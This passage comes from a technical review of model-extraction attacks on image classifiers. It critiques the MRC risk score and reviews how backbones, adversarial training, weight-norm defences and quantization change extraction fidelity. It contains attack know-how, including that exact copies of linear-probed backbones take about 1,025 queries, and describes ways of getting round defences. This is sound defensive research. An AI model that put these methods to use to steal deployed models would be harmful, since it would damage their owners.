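| Different convolutional families | 225 | 191 | 175 |
| A LeViT model and a convolutional network | 240 | 227 | 76 |
| All | 600 | 497 | 365 |

Within families, the MRC rule is right on 114 of 135 pairs, or 84%. This is close to the comparator's 88.89%, so the result is not due to training. The 84% depends heavily on the WideResNets, which make up more than half of the pairs. For DenseNets and LeViT models, MRC is right on only two-thirds of pairs.

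In comparisons between families, the LeViT models account for most of MRC's failures. Their scores are among the lowest on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, which implies they are easy to copy, but their measured fidelity is usually lower than that of the convolutional networks. Without the LeViT models, MRC is right on 269 of the remaining 330 pairs (82%) and accuracy on 254 (77%). The comparator's 55.38% therefore understates how well MRC works for an owner choosing among convolutional networks.

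Zhang and colleagues suggest that kernel theory does not adequately capture the difference between transformers and other networks. MRC depends on gradients, so differences in their size could also distort the comparison. The fidelities may also be misleading, because the LeViT surrogates learn slowly and had only a quarter of their victims' training time. Longer training might raise their fidelity considerably, which would make some of MRC's wrong predictions correct and some of the correct predictions based on accuracy wrong.

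An owner always knows which family a model belongs to, so a simple way to combine the predictors is to use MRC within a family and accuracy between families. This rule is right on 532 of the 600 pairs (88.7%), less than a percentage point below the trained comparator. That figure is slightly inflated because the rule was chosen using the same results. But the rule needs none of the 80 attacks required to train a comparator, so it would eliminate the setup work calculated earlier.

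#### A rule based on the architecture's name

Wider networks were usually easier to copy and deeper ones harder, so an owner could rank ResNets and WideResNets from most to least vulnerable by name alone, putting wider networks first and, among equally wide ones, shallower networks first. This rule correctly orders 78 of the 90 pairs within those two families, compared with 84 for MRC.

Most of the difference between MRC and the name comes from CelebA. On the other four datasets, MRC is right on 66 of 72 pairs and the name on 65. On CelebA, where depth doesn't have its usual effect, MRC is right on all 18 pairs and the name on 13. The CelebA result is the best evidence that MRC detects something about the trained victim beyond its design, but it involves only nine networks.

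All 80 victims also followed nearly the same training recipe, with one victim per architecture and dataset. The comparison test therefore includes no pair with the same architecture but different training, though an owner might well need to choose between two such versions. The paper's only victims with a different recipe are three adversarially trained ResNets, which were not part of the test.

### Retests with other attackers

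Zhang and colleagues then kept the trained comparator and changed the attack. In one retest, the attacker queried CIFAR-10 victims with images from CIFAR-100. In another, the attacker received only hard labels. The last two limited the attacker to 20,000 queries. In one of these, the attacker chose images the surrogate was uncertain about, and in the other, images spread widely across those available (K-centre).

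Each cell gives the comparison accuracy for accuracy alone, MRC alone and both, in that order.

| Attack | All pairs | Same family |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.00 / 70.42 / 89.58% | 53.70 / 88.89 / 79.63% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 88.33 / 55.00 / 90.42% | 55.56 / 75.93 / 72.22% |
| Hard labels | 91.67 / 51.67 / 92.08% | 72.22 / 68.52 / 79.63% |
| 20,000 uncertain queries | 91.25 / 52.50 / 91.25% | 64.81 / 72.22 / 72.22% |
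| 20,000 spread-out queries | 90.00 / 52.50 / 91.25% | 57.41 / 72.22 / 72.22% |

Over all pairs, MRC alone predicts barely better than guessing, and adding it to accuracy improves the prediction by between zero and 2.1 points. In the retest with uncertain queries, the owner would have done just as well with accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both predictors remain effective.

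MRC's overall result may have fallen from 70.42% largely because of the dataset, not the attackers. The first retest covers only CIFAR-10 victims, and the other three probably do too. Accuracy alone scored 97% to 99% on between-family pairs in all four retests, which is closer to the simple accuracy rule's 100% on CIFAR-10 under the original attack than to its 90% across the five datasets. CIFAR-10 is also MRC's worst dataset overall, because of the LeViT models. Under the original attack, the simple MRC rule is right on only 58 of the 120 CIFAR-10 pairs, or 48%.

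Changing the attacker probably did matter within families. Under the original attack, the MRC rule correctly orders 25 of the 27 within-family pairs on CIFAR-10 (93%), compared with 69% to 76% in the retests. The retests used the trained comparator, so the figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest that the order of similar victims is less stable than that of very different ones.

If the retests used only CIFAR-10 victims, the comparator had also seen most of these pairs during training, labeled with the results of the original attack. In that case, a good result shows that the victims mostly kept their order when the attack changed, but is weak evidence of how the comparator would judge a new model. Many of these pairs were also easy to rank, because under the original attack, copies of every LeViT model on CIFAR-10 were at least 6.8 points less faithful than copies of any convolutional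 network.

### Shared victims and mirror images

The test examples are not independent of the training examples. Suppose one example lists victim A's numbers followed by victim B's, with a label showing that A is riskier. Its mirror image puts B's numbers first and reverses the label. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the comparator has effectively seen the answer.

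Zhang and colleagues describe switching the order of each pair before dividing the examples into training and test sets. If they divided the 1,200 examples at random, the training set would have contained the reversed version of about 192 of the 240 test examples (80%). Their description is also consistent with keeping both versions of each pair in the same set.

Keeping them together would not fully solve the problem, because each victim appears in pairs with 15 others. If the training set shows that A is riskier than C and C is riskier than B, the comparator can infer that A is riskier than B. It can also learn to recognise individual victims by their values. For example, an accuracy of 92.97% with an MRC of 0.00350 identifies one particular WideResNet. The test therefore measures how well the comparator fills in missing comparisons between known victims, whereas an owner wants to know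 how well it handles a victim it has never seen.

The published results suggest that this may have inflated the comparator's score with MRC alone. With accuracy alone, the comparator scored 85.00% over all pairs, close to the untrained rule's 83%. With MRC alone, it scored 70.42%, compared with 61% for the rule. Some of that gain may reflect a real but complicated relationship between MRC and fidelity, and some may come from recognising victims. Only a test on new victims could show how much each contributes.

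The test sets are also small. If the 54 within-family examples were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 78% to 95% for MRC alone and from 67% to 88% for both predictors. These overlap, so the apparent harm from adding accuracy could be due to chance. Over all pairs, the intervals are 80% to 89% for accuracy alone and 85% to 93% for both. The true uncertainty is larger, because one surrogate that turns out badly by chance affects every pair that includes its victim. Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each comparison and no repeated splits.

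### Small gaps in fidelity

The comparator predicts which of two victims had the higher fidelity, however small the difference. In 60 of the 135 within-family pairs, the difference is less than one percentage point. Each victim has only one surrogate, so a second attack might reverse the order in many of these pairs.

The uncertainty from the choice of test images is largest on CelebA, where the test set has only 3,992 images and the standard error is about 0.7 points. The surrogate's random starting weights add further variation, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

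This problem may make MRC look worse than it is. Its rule is right on 69 of the 75 within-family pairs with a gap of at least one point, but on only 45 of the 60 closer pairs. The gap averages 0.8 points across its 21 errors, and the largest is 2.5. An owner who used MRC to choose between two similar models would therefore have lost little by choosing wrongly. The accuracy rule's largest within-family error is 6.7 points, for two WideResNets on CIFAR-100.

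### Families of three

Zhang and colleagues also report Kendall correlations between MRC and fidelity within each family. A successful score should have a correlation near −1. With three models and no ties, the coefficient can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. A random order gives −1 one time in six, so the perfect correlation for the three CIFAR-10 ResNets is weak evidence.

The six WideResNets provide better evidence. On CIFAR-10 their correlation is −0.87, which means MRC puts 14 of the 15 pairs in the right order. A random ordering would do at least that well less than 1% of the time (6 of the 720 possible orders). MRC also misorders at most two pairs of WideResNets on each of the other datasets. The results across datasets are not fully independent, because the same six designs are used each time.

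The correlations for the small families change sharply with the settings. Zhang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio (the share of large-margin inputs) and the floor on the eigenvalues. The table gives the resulting Kendall correlations on CIFAR-10 and the number of correctly ordered pairs each one implies.

| Setting | ResNet | WideResNet | DenseNet | LeViT | Right order, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
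| Default (ratio 0.5, floor 0.5) | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 25 |
| Ratio 0 | 0.33 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 23 |
| Ratio 1 | −1.00 | −0.87 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 23 |
| Floor 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.73 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 22 |
| Floor 5 | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 20 |

The mixing ratio matters less than the correlations suggest. Changing it from 0.5 to 0 turns the ResNets' correlation from perfect to slightly wrong, but lowers the total only from 25 pairs to 23. The floor matters more because it also affects the larger WideResNet family.

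Zhang and colleagues chose the default settings from these same CIFAR-10 results, which favours the defaults on that dataset. On the other four datasets, which are a fairer test, the MRC rule is right on 89 of 108 within-family pairs (82%), compared with 93% on CIFAR-10.

### A hard pair on STL-10

The STL-10 victim models WideResNet34-2 and DenseNet121 are almost equally accurate, but the DenseNet was far easier to copy.

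| | WideResNet34-2 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim accuracy | 85.19% | 85.33% |
| Surrogate accuracy | 66.08% | 82.00% |
| Fidelity | 67.61% | 84.51% |
| MRC with 100 inputs | 0.00563 | 0.00278 |
| MRC with 200 inputs | 0.01311 | 0.00637 |
| MRC with 400 inputs | 0.02709 | 0.02611 |

Both rules correctly rank the DenseNet as riskier. But the accuracies differ by only 0.14 points, or about 11 of STL-10's 8,000 test images, and the MRC scores by only 4% at the default sample size of 400 inputs. An owner who saw these numbers would reasonably treat the two models as equally risky, even though their measured fidelities differ by 16.9 points.

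With 100 or 200 inputs, the WideResNet's score is about twice the DenseNet's, which reflects their difference in fidelity much better than the scores from 400 inputs do. Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 roughly doubled the WideResNet's score and quadrupled the DenseNet's, leaving the two scores almost equal. This happened even though a larger sample should give a more accurate estimate, according to Zhang and colleagues.

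The same thing happened to all three DenseNets on STL-10. Their scores rose by factors of 4.1 to 5.3, while those of the ResNets and WideResNets rose by factors of 2.1 to 2.4. As a result, MRC ranks all nine pairs of a DenseNet and a ResNet correctly with 200 inputs and all nine incorrectly with 400. Of the 45 STL-10 pairs from different convolutional families, MRC ranks 43 correctly with 100 inputs and 28 with 400.

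Zhang and colleagues attribute inaccurate scores for DenseNets and LeViT models on other datasets to samples that are too small for networks with so many parameters. The STL-10 results contradict this explanation. They look more like the effect of the numerical problems that appear to affect the DenseNet scores on CIFAR-100. A model's owner can check for such problems with little compute by calculating the score from nested samples of several sizes and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

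The surrogates' accuracies may explain why fidelity differed so much. Both victims learned the task well from 5,000 labelled images. The DenseNet surrogate, trained on its victim's answers to the same images, was only three points less accurate than its victim. The WideResNet surrogate was 19 points less accurate, which by itself kept its fidelity below 81%. The WideResNet may need more than 100 passes through such a small dataset, in which case the gap is due more to how the attacker trained the surrogate than to what the victim had learned.

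Training a DenseNet on the WideResNet's answers would help settle this. If that surrogate reached a fidelity near 85%, the WideResNet victim would be no safer than the DenseNet, and its apparent protection would come from the attacker's choice of architecture. If fidelity stayed near 68%, the WideResNet's answers would be harder to learn from, and a useful score would have to differ widely between the two victims.

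### What fidelity leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of fidelity would not fully describe the copy. Baltz and colleagues found that near-equivalent surrogates of an income classifier disagreed with one another, and they found similar disagreement in medical images and text. They measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least one variant contradicts the original surrogate, and discrepancy, the largest share on which any single variant does so.

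For a classifier of chest X-rays, fidelity stayed close to 96% for all the variants. With one of the two attacks, ambiguity ranged from 30% to 72%, depending on the number of units switched off, while discrepancy stayed below 4.4%. Each variant therefore agreed with the original on nearly all patients, but different variants disagreed with it about different patients.

The high ambiguity is partly due to the number of variants. With 5,000 at each setting, a few unusual ones can add many images to the count. Discrepancy is easier to interpret because it describes a single variant.

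Baltz and colleagues also found that, on tasks that predict income and employment, surrogates with similar fidelity varied noticeably in how differently they treated white and Black people. One measure, for example, was the difference in how often each group receives a positive prediction. A thief who deployed one of these surrogates might reproduce the victim's decisions well on average but distribute the errors differently.

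These differences matter when choosing between victims, because two classifiers can have the same extraction risk even if one yields a copy that is much more useful for preparing attacks. Zhang and colleagues compare MRC only with fidelity on ordinary test images, so it is unknown whether the score predicts these other aspects of a copy.

Oksuz and colleagues give a simpler example of what testing can miss. A surrogate of a decision tree can have high fidelity on ordinary inputs while missing branches that those inputs rarely reach. Those branches would matter to an attacker looking for unusual inputs that the victim accepts.

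### Other predictors to compare it with

No other research group appears to have published a replication of the MER-Inspector results. Recent studies propose other properties that could also predict risk. Xiao and colleagues found that victim models trained to have larger weights are harder to copy. This is close to what MRC measures in theory, because a network that starts with small weights and ends with large ones has a large weight change. An owner can calculate the size of the weights in seconds, so MRC would need to predict risk clearly better to justify the extra computation.

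The backbone may also predict risk, given the results for foundation models in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, and an owner knows it without any calculation. The two ResNet-34 victims in *Attackers Can Do Better* support victim accuracy as a predictor even within one architecture, but the ResNets in Zhang and colleagues' study, which differ in depth, mostly contradict it. None of these studies tests its predictor on the same victims used to test MRC.

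### A stronger test

The most important change would be to test the comparator on victims outside its training set. Researchers should split the victims into training and test groups before forming any pairs. They could then hold out whole families, and finally whole datasets, to measure how well the comparator generalizes. The LeViT results suggest that a comparator trained only on convolutional networks would do badly on a transformer if it relied on MRC.

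A different comparator would remove the problem of mirror images. It would first calculate a single risk score $s$ for each victim and then compare the two scores:

$$\Pr(A \text{ is riskier than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}.$$

Swapping A and B changes the probability from $p$ to $1-p$, so the two orders always give consistent answers and only one needs to be included. The scores also put all the victims in a single ranking. The existing comparator doesn't guarantee this, and could rate A riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A.

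Each victim would need several surrogates with different random seeds, trained until fidelity stopped rising. Researchers could then exclude pairs of victims whose order is uncertain, or weight each ranking error by the gap in fidelity. They should copy every victim with the same few surrogate architectures as well as with its own. This would show whether a victim is hard to copy because its answers are hard to learn or because its architecture learns slowly.

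The victims should include several versions of each architecture that differ in training data, settings and duration. Otherwise a score can predict risk well just because it differs between architectures. Researchers should also choose the sample size, mixing ratio and eigenvalue floor using one group of victims and keep them unchanged for the rest.

One attack is not enough to rank victims. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity as a curve against the number of queries, and the number of queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity. These curves would show whether two victims swap ranks as the query budget grows, as some did in the experiments with generated images. Also measuring fidelity on altered images would test whether the score predicts how useful the copy is for further attacks.

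The evaluation should then use the same victims to compare MRC with methods that need fewer resources: accuracy, the architecture's name, the size of the weights and a small pilot attack. Confidence intervals should come from resampling victims, because resampling pairs would count the same surrogate's result as many separate observations.

A useful version of this test is feasible. Twenty victims for one task form 190 pairs. Copying each victim with five seeds under three attacks takes 300 surrogates. At the 2,980 seconds that Zhang and colleagues needed for their largest model, that is about ten days on their machine, plus the time to train the victims. Training the surrogates for longer would increase the time proportionally, but most of the networks in their experiment are smaller and would take less time.

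## Training choices that change extraction risk

Owners already know whether they started a classifier from a public backbone, whether they trained it on adversarial examples and how precisely they store its weights. If these choices reliably changed extraction risk, they would be the easiest predictors to obtain, because they require no measurements.

A training choice can change the function the victim learns, which should make copying easier or harder for most attackers. It can also give some attackers something in common with the victim, which helps only those attackers. A score computed from the victim alone can reflect a change in the function, but not what a particular attacker shares with it.

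### Public backbones

Many owners start from a backbone that someone else trained on a large collection of images. They replace its last layer with one for their own classes, then train either that layer alone (linear probing) or the whole network (full fine-tuning).

*Examining the Threat Landscape* compares victims built on seven backbones. Four are ResNets pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The other three are vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of small patches, pre-trained on 14 million photographs from a larger version of ImageNet. The victims' tasks are CIFAR-10, Indoor-67 (67 types of indoor scene) and Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object). The attacker sends 5,000 ImageNet photographs and uses the hard labels returned to train the last layer of a ViT-L/16, the largest of the seven backbones.

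The table gives victim accuracy and then fidelity for the linear-probed victims.

| Victim's backbone | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74 / 73.20% | 54.70 / 40.22% | 67.75 / 46.23% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96 / 77.85% | 58.06 / 39.63% | 74.36 / 52.39% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24 / 71.56% | 45.97 / 44.70% | 58.47 / 44.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64 / 75.39% | 51.49 / 36.72% | 74.78 / 56.75% |
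| ViT-S/16 | 86.38 / 82.31% | 78.51 / 49.70% | 84.78 / 54.22% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12 / 91.10% | 82.76 / 46.79% | 87.67 / 54.72% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61 / 94.28% | 87.39 / 60.52% | 94.13 / 62.94% |

The ViT victims were easier to copy than the ResNets, except on Caltech-256, where ResNet-101 was copied with higher fidelity than two of the ViTs. According to the paper, owners who choose a stronger backbone get higher accuracy but also a model that is easier to steal.

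Accuracy could explain much of this difference. Across the seven victims, accuracy and fidelity have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.80 on Indoor-67 and 0.89 on Caltech-256. On CIFAR-10, the ViT-L/16 victim was 97.61% accurate and its surrogate was 94.53% accurate, so fidelity had to be at least 92.1%. The same calculation for the ResNet-18 victim gives a lower limit of 63.7%.

Full fine-tuning brings the ResNets much closer to the ViTs in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the six fully fine-tuned victims were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate, and fidelity ranged only from 90.89% to 94.01%. ViT-B/16 was harder to copy than three of the four ResNets. On Indoor-67, the two ViTs still had higher fidelity (55.97% and 53.96%, against 41.27% to 49.48% for the ResNets), but they were also still more accurate. On Caltech-256, ViT-B/16 was the most accurate victim at 95.14%, but its fidelity of 56.98% was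 below that of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

The two sets of results together contain pairs of victims with nearly equal accuracy. Each cell again gives accuracy and then fidelity.

| Task | Linear-probed ViT | Fully fine-tuned ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16: 97.61 / 94.28% | ResNet-50: 97.62 / 93.80% |
| Indoor-67 | ViT-S/16: 78.51 / 49.70% | ResNet-34: 78.73 / 41.42% |
| Indoor-67 | ViT-B/16: 82.76 / 46.79% | ResNet-101: 82.61 / 49.48% |
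| Caltech-256 | ViT-S/16: 84.78 / 54.22% | ResNet-50: 86.00 / 60.23% |
| Caltech-256 | ViT-B/16: 87.67 / 54.72% | ResNet-101: 88.70 / 61.67% |

On CIFAR-10, the 21-point gap between ViT-L/16 and ResNet-18 shrinks to half a point when the ViT is compared with an equally accurate ResNet. The ViT was clearly easier to copy in one of the five pairs and harder in three. These pairs also differ in how much of the network the owner trained, so they don't prove that the backbone has no effect. But they do suggest that using a ViT instead of an equally accurate ResNet is not in itself a sign of higher extraction risk.

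### What a shared backbone gives the attacker

*Examining the Threat Landscape* proposes that ViT victims are easier to copy because the victim and the attacker have access to the same useful features, the numbers that a backbone computes from an image before the last layer. In the paper's two-dimensional plots of these features, the CIFAR-10 classes form separate clusters with the larger ViT backbones even before any training on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet clusters are less distinct. When the features already separate the classes, the victim's last layer adds little, so an attacker with similar features has little left to learn. The plots illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

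For linear probing, the advantage can be calculated. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of $d$ features that the unchanged backbone computes from image $x$. The victim's class probabilities are then

$$\text{softmax}(W\phi(x) + b),$$

where softmax turns the class scores into probabilities, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer. This is a logistic regression with $\phi(x)$ as its input. An attacker who has the backbone can compute $\phi(x)$ for every query, so the equation-solving attack on logistic regressions applies.

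ViT-L/16 produces 1,024 features, so 1,025 suitable queries with exact probabilities are enough to make a perfect copy, even though the network has 303 million parameters. The attacker must also know which backbone the owner used and how the service preprocesses images. Full fine-tuning changes the features, so this query count no longer holds exactly.

Hard labels make a large difference when there are many classes. With the victim's own ViT-L/16 backbone and 5,000 hard labels, fidelity was 94.68% on CIFAR-10 but only 60.95% on Caltech-256. The last layer has about 10,000 parameters for ten classes and 262,000 for 256, so 5,000 labels leave many more parameters undetermined in the larger layer.

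If shared features matter, an attacker should do better with the victim's backbone than with a stronger one. This was true for the ViT-S/16 victims. Switching the attacker from ViT-L/16 to ViT-S/16, which has a fourteenth as many parameters, raised fidelity from 82.31% to 84.63% on CIFAR-10, from 49.70% to 58.73% on Indoor-67 and from 54.22% to 61.23% on Caltech-256. But for the ResNet victims, switching to the victim's backbone lowered fidelity in eight of 12 cases, so sharing a backbone seems to help only if its features suit the task.

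*No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing victims with equal accuracy, using attackers with and without the backbone. The experiments used ResNet-18 and Swin (another transformer design) on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and PubFig83 (photographs of public figures). In each pair of victims, one started from a public backbone and the other from random weights. The researchers gave the pre-trained victim less training data so that both reached the same accuracy. The attacker sent 1,000 images of the kind the victim was trained on and received its raw outputs.

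The table gives fidelity for the victim trained from scratch and then for the pre-trained victim, averaged over three seeds.

| Accuracy of both victims | Surrogate trained from scratch | Surrogate started from the same backbone |
|---|---|---|
| About 68% | 74.8 / 66.9% | 75.8 / 78.5% |
| About 74% | 44.6 / 43.7% | 53.6 / 65.1% |
| About 35% | 38.1 / 30.5% | 37.9 / 52.9% |
| About 35% | 35.8 / 18.3% | 29.9 / 53.3% |

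In every pair, the pre-trained victim was harder to copy for an attacker who started from scratch and easier for one who started from the same backbone. The effect of pre-training on extraction risk therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker shares the victim's backbone. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports the same pattern, with surrogates trained from scratch copying the pre-trained victim particularly poorly.

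These victims were weak classifiers, and the difference in training data within each pair may also have contributed to the reversal. Still, the reversal is consistent and often large, and the backbone is public, so the owner should plan for an attacker who has it. Refusing to name the backbone offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a surrogate from each popular backbone and keep the one that best predicts victim answers held back from training.

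### Adversarial training

Some owners add adversarial examples to the training data so that small alterations to an image no longer cause errors. Two studies differ on whether this makes the classifier easier or harder to extract.

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarial training makes extraction easier. They generated adversarial examples with FGSM, which alters an image in a single step that raises the network's loss, and PGD, which takes several smaller steps. They added these to the original training set and retrained the victims. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the victims were ResNet-34s pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker queried these victims with up to 50,000 unrelated ImageNet photographs, received soft labels and trained a VGG-16, which has a different architecture.

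The table shows fidelity on SVHN. The strength is the limit on how far the method could alter each pixel.

| Victim's training | Victim accuracy | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| FGSM, strength 0.05 | 96.54% | 61.42% | 76.79% | 86.92% |
| FGSM, strength 0.10 | 96.41% | 63.35% | 78.74% | 86.97% |
| FGSM, strength 0.15 | 96.37% | 61.85% | 76.03% | 84.62% |
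| PGD, strength 0.05 | 96.40% | 63.37% | 75.59% | 87.37% |
| PGD, strength 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.83% | 76.76% | 86.28% |
| PGD, strength 0.15 | 96.42% | 63.34% | 75.29% | 85.54% |

Victim accuracy hardly varied, so it can't explain the differences. Adversarial training raised fidelity by up to 8.3 points at 15,000 queries, but by at most 2.5 points at 50,000. It seems to reduce the number of queries an attacker needs more than it raises the fidelity they eventually reach. The paper also tests a strength of 0.03, but at the two smaller budgets it reports identical results for FGSM and PGD, probably because of a copying error.

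The copies also retained much of the victim models' resistance to adversarial examples. Adversarial training may therefore make a stolen copy more valuable, as well as making the original model easier to extract.

Zhang and colleagues report the opposite result for three ResNets on CIFAR-10. As in their main experiment, the attacker had the training images and the victim's design. Each cell lists the value for ordinary training first and the value for adversarial training second.

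| Victim | Victim accuracy | Fidelity | MRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.94 → 77.59% | 81.35 → 77.37% | 0.00353 → 0.01418 |
| ResNet32 | 91.66 → 76.30% | 80.88 → 73.66% | 0.00405 → 0.01500 |
| ResNet44 | 92.41 → 82.29% | 80.31 → 77.69% | 0.00736 → 0.00994 |

They treat the lower fidelity as evidence that adversarial training protects a model, but their victim models also lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy. This was apparently because the models were trained only on altered images, whereas Khaled and colleagues used original images too. By the earlier linear fit for CIFAR-10 (1.27 points of fidelity per point of accuracy), that loss alone would have lowered fidelity by 13 to 20 points, but fidelity fell by only 3 to 7.

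The adversarially trained ResNets were therefore easier to copy than their accuracy would suggest, which fits the result of Khaled and colleagues. The estimate is rough because it comes mostly from differences between network families, but it does show that the two studies need not contradict each other. Adversarial training could make a function easier to copy while the accompanying loss of accuracy lowers fidelity.

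The attackers also differed in their images and surrogate designs, and no experiment has varied these separately. Adversarial training may make a victim's outputs change more smoothly between images, so that its outputs on unrelated photographs reveal more about how it classifies real inputs. In that case, the effect should shrink when the attacker has the training images. Running both attacks on victims of equal accuracy would test this.

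The nominal training strengths are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, but their search took three steps of 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.03 unless it started from a random point.

These six ResNets also provide evidence in favour of MRC. Lower MRC went with higher fidelity in all 15 possible pairs, whereas victim accuracy gave the right order in 12. Because the six include two versions of each architecture, this is the clearest sign so far that MRC responds to training as well as to architecture. The test is small, though, and Zhang and colleagues had chosen the score's settings partly from results on the three ordinary ResNets. The SVHN victims in Khaled and colleagues' study would be a harder test, since their accuracy stayed level while fidelity rose. If adversarial training raised MRC there too, MRC would rank them in the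 wrong order.

### Larger weights

Xiao and colleagues propose a training method designed to make extraction harder. It builds on theoretical work about recovering a network from examples of its inputs and outputs. The difficulty of recovery in that work grows polynomially with a quantity linked to the norm of each layer's weight matrix (the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input). A network with larger norms should therefore take more examples to learn.

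Their method adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$\text{loss} = L(F(x), y) + \frac{\varphi}{\sum_{i=1}^{z}\lVert W_i\rVert}.$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss for the victim's answer $F(x)$ and the true label $y$, $W_i$ is the weight matrix of a layer, and $\varphi$ sets the strength of the extra term. In each pass through the data, the method picks $z$ layers at random, which is meant to keep training from breaking down. Xiao and colleagues set both $\varphi$ and $z$ to 5, so the extra term is 0.5 when the norms of the chosen layers add up to 10 and 0.1 when they add up to 50. Training can therefore lower the total loss by enlarging the weights, but the gain shrinks as the weights grow.

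The method lowered the victim models' accuracy by 1.48 points on clothing images and 1.78 on CIFAR-10. The table gives fidelity without and then with the defence for three attacks, using both standard surrogate training and the improved training that Xiao and colleagues developed.

| Attack and surrogate training | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DFME, standard | 58.63 → 16.10% | 91.35 → 79.52% |
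| DFME, improved | 94.32 → 29.51% | 98.99 → 88.05% |
| MAZE, standard | 71.47 → 58.36% | 68.82 → 61.02% |
| MAZE, improved | 96.50 → 72.83% | 82.54 → 65.04% |
| ActiveThief, standard | 78.07 → 65.92% | 83.54 → 83.39% |
| ActiveThief, improved | 86.28 → 72.89% | 87.86 → 85.95% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence lowers fidelity by up to 58.81%, but the largest fall in the paper's results is 64.81 points, for DFME with improved training. Extraction risk depends on the best attack, so the change in the highest fidelity is more informative. The highest fidelity fell from 96.50% to 72.89% on clothing images and from 98.99% to 88.05% on CIFAR-10. These reductions are substantial for a small loss of accuracy, but much smaller than the figure in the abstract.

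The protection also depends on where the queries come from. DFME and MAZE generate artificial images, while ActiveThief selects real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered ActiveThief's fidelity by only 0.15 points with standard training and 1.91 with improved training. Two existing defences that alter the victim's answers lowered standard ActiveThief's fidelity more, to 81.21% and 79.16%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the theory assumes artificial training data, and that an attacker with real images mainly learns the task instead of the victim's particular weights.

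The size of the weights is also a poor predictor of extraction risk on its own, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Many image classifiers, including standard ResNets, contain normalization steps that rescale a layer's outputs to a fixed range. Doubling the weights right before such a step leaves the model's answers unchanged. An owner could raise the weight norms this way without making the model harder to copy for an attacker who queries it. If the training method works, it must change the function as well as the weights.

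The norm might therefore help an owner compare only versions of one architecture with the same normalization and similar training, not a ResNet with a ViT. Weight decay, a common training option that keeps weights small, should make a victim easier to copy if the argument is right, but Xiao and colleagues do not test this.

They also do not test an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could start the surrogate with larger weights, add the same term to its loss or switch to real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attacker would have little reason to switch, because improved DFME still reached 88.05% against the defended victim, while ActiveThief, which uses real images, reached 85.95%. But an attacker with a small query budget would have good reason to use real images.

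### Quantization

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, so that it runs on phones and other small devices. An owner can quantize a finished model or simulate the lower precision during further training.

*DivQAT* (Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu, 2025) compared ResNet-18 victims before and after quantization. One attacker sent up to 50,000 real images from a different dataset and received soft labels. Against victims trained at lower precision, the surrogate's error was 0.2 points lower on CIFAR-10, 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, 6.3 points higher on German traffic signs and unchanged on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 victim was itself 3.4 points more accurate after this training, which could explain much of the surrogate's improvement on that dataset.

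Quantization has no consistent effect in these results, and some of them look unreliable. For traffic signs, the paper reports identical surrogate errors for both quantization methods under each of the three attacks, even though the victims had different accuracies. For SVHN, the error of MAZE's surrogate was 7.18% for the original victim, 49.90% when the victim was quantized after training, and 6.56% when it was trained at lower precision. The 49.90% looks more like a failed attack than a lasting property of the victim. An owner has no good reason to treat ordinary quantization as either a protection or a danger.

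*DivQAT* also proposes a version of quantization that is meant to resist extraction. While the quantized model $f_Q$ learns the true labels, an extra term rewards it for giving different probabilities from the original model $f_L$:

$$L = L_{CE} - \alpha\,D_{KL}(f_Q \,\|\, f_L).$$

$L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the true labels, $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. The attacker copies the quantized model and never sees the original, so the distance between them can help only if the altered probabilities are harder to learn from.

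Khaled and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible in most cases, because they compare the defended victim with the full-precision one. A victim with ordinary quantization is a fairer comparison. For the attacker with real images, the table shows how much the defence raised each model's error compared with ordinary training at lower precision.

| Dataset | Increase in the victim's error | Increase in the surrogate's error |
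|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.51 points | 3.12 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.05 points | 6.77 points |
| Traffic signs | −0.35 points | 1.85 points |
| SVHN | 3.50 points | 11.75 points |

On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the accuracy of the owner's model more than that of the attacker's surrogate, and on CIFAR-100 the losses were similar. The defence worked much better against the two attacks that use artificial images. On SVHN, it raised the error of DFME's surrogate from 6.64% to 84.06%. Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that changing the probabilities may not stop attackers who use only hard labels.

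### Differentially private training

Differentially private training, usually done with DP-SGD (the method *ML-Doctor* tested), limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. Its guarantee does not prevent someone from copying the model's answers.

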